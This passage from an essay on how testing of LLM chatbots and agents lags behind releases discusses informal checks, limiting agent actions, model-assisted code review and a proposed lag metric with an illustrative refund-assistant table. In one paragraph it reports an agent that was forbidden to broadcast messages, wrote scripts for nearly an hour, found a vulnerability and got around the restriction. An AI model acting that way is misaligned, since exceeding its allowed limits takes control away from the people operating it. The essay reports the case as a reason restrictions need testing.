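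The argument has some force. One participant building a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, read the lines aloud and scored each on whether it sounded like that character. It is hard to think of an automatic metric that would do better. The testers at OpenAI who felt that something was off about the new GPT-4o were right, despite encouraging scores that turned out to be misleading.

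But informal checks, though a sensible way to begin, are much better at discovering problems than at measuring them. A designer who tries 30 conversations can easily miss a rare fault, and can't tell by feel whether the pass rate has fallen from 80% to 77% since last month's version. The interviews also don't show how many failures the checks caught, since they recorded only what practitioners said about them. Eleven participants were trying to make their informal methods repeatable, so they evidently didn't think feel alone was enough, but most had not got as far as they wanted.

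### Making the system do less

Pan and colleagues note a paradox in their results, which is that builders named reliability as their biggest difficulty, yet their agents had reached real users. They found that teams manage this by limiting what an agent may do. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 16 of the 20 interviewed teams used predefined workflows. Some agents could read data but not change it, and others had to pass checks in an isolated copy of the system first. A team that restricts its agent in this way has far fewer situations to test, so modest methods may be enough.

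This is a very good answer when the danger is something the chatbot might do. The retailer can program the refund tool to reject any order delivered more than 30 days ago, unless an employee approves an exception for faulty goods. A few conventional tests can then check that the tool enforces this rule whatever the model requests. The chatbot may still promise a customer 90 days, though, and Air Canada was held responsible for what its chatbot had said, not for anything it had done. The retailer could also have ordinary software insert the return period into each reply, but it can't prepare a fixed sentence for everything customers ask, which is why it needs a language model.

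Human approval is also harder to arrange for a public chatbot. About half of the agents in the survey mainly served employees, who can often recognise a bad answer and have colleagues to ask. A shop's customer is usually the only person who reads the reply, and is asking because they don't know the policy.

Restrictions on agents also need testing. A participant in the study by Lyu and colleagues described an agent that was not allowed to broadcast messages but spent nearly an hour writing scripts, found a vulnerability and got around the restriction. Pan and colleagues studied only systems in production or on trial, so they could not count the projects that teams abandoned because a safely restricted version was no longer useful.

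### Will better models do the testing?

After the Claude Code incident in spring 2026, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on the changes that had introduced the faults. InfoQ (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, when given enough of the surrounding code, found the bug that made Claude Code lose its earlier reasoning, while the previous model, Opus 4.6, missed it, as human reviewers had. This is a single bug that engineers had already found, and the report doesn't give the number of false alarms. But models have improved a lot since then, so the case for leaving this kind of search to them is probably stronger now.

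The example is less reassuring because Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April, three weeks after the bug reached users and six days after engineers had fixed it. Anthropic released the model with the instruction to write shorter replies, and that instruction caused a separate regression. No code was wrong in that case, so a reviewer could not have found the fault by reading the change. Somebody had to measure the change's effect with a broad enough set of tests.

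Models can make such measurement cheaper by writing test cases, playing customers and scoring replies. They still can't settle what the retailer wants when its policy doesn't cover a case, such as whether a kettle that was opened but never filled counts as unused. A person has to decide that before a test can have a right answer. People also have reason to keep checking the models' work, since none of the six models Epoch AI tried on its own tasks in late 2026 met its standard for employees.

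Better models also speed up releases. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 builders, of whom 16 said that coding agents had made their work faster and none reported a slowdown. One said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines of code to 10,000 or 20,000, and that coworkers had begun to give up reading them. The lag will shrink only if models speed up evaluation more than they speed up everything else. A team can help by using some of the saved time for testing, but there are no figures on how many do.

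### How to measure the lag

The most basic objection to the claim is that nobody has measured the lag over time. A survey at one moment can show that practice is poor, but not whether it is falling further behind or catching up. The four practitioner studies don't establish a trend either, because they covered different people and different products. The apparent progress from ad hoc metrics at Microsoft to evaluations that steer the development of coding agents may only reflect that specialists in coding agents were ahead of everyone else all along.

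A direct measure would need three dates for each change to a chatbot: when the team released it, when the team replaced it, and when the team first had enough evidence to confirm or rule out a fall in quality. The team would have to decide beforehand how large a fall matters and how certain it needs to be. The time from release to evidence is the lag, and it is zero if tests before release have already settled the matter. A version counts against the team if its replacement arrives before the evidence does. For the refund assistant, the record might look like this:

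| Prompt version | Released | Replaced | Enough evidence | Lag | Evidence before replacement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 December | 13 January | 22 December | 21 days | Yes |
| 38 | 13 January | 20 January | 5 February | 23 days | No |
| 39 | 20 January | 10 March | 24 February | 35 days | Yes |

The retailer evaluated version 38, which caused the 90-day answers, almost as quickly as version 37, but it fell behind because version 38 lasted only a week. The assistant handled 140,000 conversations in that week. The number of conversations before the evidence arrived would describe the risk to customers better than the number of days.

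If most versions at most operators had a "no" in the last column, the claim would be true. To find out whether the lag is growing, researchers would have to follow the same operators for several years and apply the same standard of evidence throughout, because a team could otherwise shorten its lag by accepting weaker evidence. They would also have to include changes that suppliers make without notice, which have no release date in the operator's records. To estimate the lag for those changes, an outside tester could plant harmless faults in a copy of the chatbot at random times and record how long the team's monitoring takes to find them.
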